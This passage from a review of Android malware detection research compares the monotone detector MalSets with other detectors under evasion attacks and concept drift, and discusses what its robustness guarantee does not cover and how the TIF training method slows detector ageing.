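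However, a simpler method did better on both measures. It removes every feature that the example attacks lowered and trains an ordinary random forest on the rest. No attack succeeded against that forest. Both methods depend on examples of what attackers can do, so their resistance could become outdated as attackers find new kinds of change. The paper doesn't test either method over time.

### How MalSets keeps the strongest evidence

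Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce the cost of a monotone detector. It uses DREBIN's strings but processes them differently:

1. A general text encoder converts each string into a list of 3,072 numbers. It can do this for any string, including names that never appeared in training.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, one for each channel. It handles every string separately.
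3. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value from any string in the app.
4. The final step adds up the 200 channels, using weights that can't be negative.

If S is the app's set of strings, r_j(S) the value of channel j and w_j its weight, the score is

f(S) = b + the sum over all channels j of w_j × r_j(S), with every w_j ≥ 0

where b is a constant. When an attacker adds a set A of strings, each channel becomes

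r_j(S with A) = the larger of r_j(S) and r_j(A)

This can't be lower than r_j(S), so the score can't fall. Suppose an app has two channels with values of 2.0 and 0.5 and weights of 1.0 and 0.4, for a score of 2.2. If the added strings reach only 0.3 in the first channel but 0.8 in the second, the first stays at 2.0, the second rises to 0.8, and the score rises to 2.32.

The earlier test of a similar network showed that keeping the highest values isn't enough without the final constraint. That constraint applies only to the last step, so the network that reads the strings can take any form. Older designs need constraints on much more of the network. When Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer of DeepDrebin non-negative, an attacker with full knowledge could still hide all the malware the detector had caught. Restricting all its layers stopped the attacks but cut its F1 from 37.5 to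 13.1.

Reading unfamiliar names could also help with drift, since 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. The other detectors in the study used a fixed list of 10,000 strings. Its coverage was low from the start and barely changed over time, with a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year and 27% in the test period.

### Thirty months of attacks

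Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets and twelve existing detectors on Hypercube's apps from 2021, chose settings using the first half of 2022, and tested on the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month they updated each detector with 400 newly labelled apps. They used the five attacks compared earlier, which range from blind random additions to additions chosen with full knowledge of the detector.

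None of the five attacks ever evaded MalSets. All five only add features, which MalSets is guaranteed to withstand, so the result confirms that the system works as designed but doesn't test the guarantee's assumptions. The attack with full knowledge hid at least 95.7% of the malware that each existing non-monotone detector would otherwise have caught, except for RAMDA, where it hid 64.4%.

In another test, Herzog and colleagues had the attacker alter all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and the altered versions replaced the originals in the monthly updates. In the basic attack, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the malware as benign. In the stealthier attack, the attacker continued until the detector's confidence was also too high for the app to be selected for labelling.

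| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, basic attack | Attack success, basic (%) | F1, stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| MalSets without the monotone final step | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 34.1 |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 25.2 | 36.2 | 25.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 55.4 | 17.7 |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 23.9 |

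MalSets had the highest F1 under both attacks, far above the older monotone detector. Without an attack, however, removing MalSets' monotone final step raised F1 by nearly 10 points. Under the basic attack, the version without that step scored only 1.7 points below MalSets, because updates on altered malware had restored much of that version's resistance.

Whether the guarantee is worth the lower F1 therefore depends on how much malware attackers would otherwise hide. The version without the monotone step would have to lose about a quarter of its detections, with false alarms unchanged, before its F1 fell to 38.4. A detector that rarely faces such attacks would do better without the constraint.

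The monotone step may also reduce F1 more as time passes. In the first half of 2022, MalSets had an F1 of 76.9, and the version without the monotone step had 79.3. Over the next 30 months, the averages were 38.4 and 48.1, so the gap widened from about 2 points to 10. Both detectors got much worse despite monthly updates. The earlier scores are somewhat inflated because Herzog and colleagues chose the settings on those months, but this is unlikely to explain such a large decline. Perhaps signs of malware become less reliable as malware changes, which would make the benign evidence that MalSets ignores more valuable.

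Being able to read new names may matter less than one would expect from the 85% figure. With the monotone final step and the text encoder, F1 was 35.0 with the list of 10,000 strings, 38.6 with a fixed list of 100,000 and 38.4 with no fixed list. So a longer list was enough to produce the whole gain in F1, although the confidence scores were more reliable when MalSets could read every string.

The text encoder, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have given MalSets an unfair advantage by learning about names from the test period. Herzog and colleagues tested three encoders older than the dataset, using the version without the monotone step. These did about as well, so the encoder's age probably didn't affect the results much.

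### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker might remove something the detector treats as suspicious, or obfuscate the code so that the extractor produces different strings. The altered program then no longer has all the features of the original, so the proof doesn't apply. The detector's form offers no protection against such changes. Herzog and colleagues describe removing signs of malware without breaking the program as an open problem, so the difficulty may offer some protection. Incer and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are more complex than adding known features.

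The guarantee also doesn't help with code that static extraction misses. If the part of the app it does extract looks harmless, the app can get a low score without further disguise.

The same is true of malware that drifts until the detector finds no evidence against it. A monotone detector could therefore miss 95% of new malware and still have an attack success rate of zero.

A monotone detector cannot separate some malware from benign apps. If a benign app contains all the recognised strings of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware with the list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. Yet F1 was almost the same in the last two cases, so most of the malware that MalSets misses probably contains distinguishing evidence that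 the model hasn't learned to use.

Monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning either. If benign apps with added signs of malware entered an update, the detector might learn to give those signs less weight. The test with altered malware in the updates doesn't cover this case. In that test, MalSets had exactly the same F1 with and without the attack, probably because the attacker found no useful additions and left the malware unchanged.

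### Learning features that stay useful

*TIF* is designed to slow a detector's ageing but does not address attacks. Ordinary training mixes samples from different months together, so a detector can rely on a pattern that was common for a few months and then disappeared. *TIF* divides the training data by month and favours patterns that work in every month.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to separate malware from goodware within each month, while allowing each class to contain several different groups. In the second, it also pays a penalty if its scores suit some months better than others. To calculate the penalty, imagine multiplying all the scores for month e by a number s, and let R_e(s) be the resulting error. The penalty is

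the average over all months e of (the slope of R_e at s = 1)²

If the slope is zero, making the scores slightly larger or smaller wouldn't reduce that month's error, so the penalty is small only when the same scores suit every month. This encourages the network to use stable features, but it can't guarantee they will remain useful after the training period.

The researchers trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps up to June 2025. For a network using DREBIN's features, the method raised AUT from 0.859 to 0.928 in 2015. By 2025, AUT was 0.616 without the method and 0.654 with it, so the method slowed ageing but was far from stopping it. It helped more with malware families already in the training data than with new ones.

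*TIF* also reduced the need for updates. In a test from 2015 to 2021, the researchers updated a detector whenever its F1 fell below 0.90. An existing method needed 65 updates, while *TIF* needed 38. A real operator couldn't use this rule directly, since calculating F1 requires the correct labels for all the new apps.

The researchers didn't test adaptive attacks, but Herzog and colleagues' comparison partly fills this gap. Without an attack, *TIF* had an F1 of 39.6, slightly better than DeepDrebin's 37.5. When an attacker who didn't know the features made random additions, 57.4% of the malware that *TIF* had detected evaded it, compared with 49.5% for DeepDrebin. When the attacker had full knowledge, all the malware that either detector had caught evaded it.

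The difference was much larger when altered malware entered the updates. Under the basic attack, DeepDrebin's F1 fell to 17.4 and *TIF*'s to 1.9. The two networks also differed in size and training settings, so learning stable features may not have caused this difference, but it didn't make the detector resistant to evasion.
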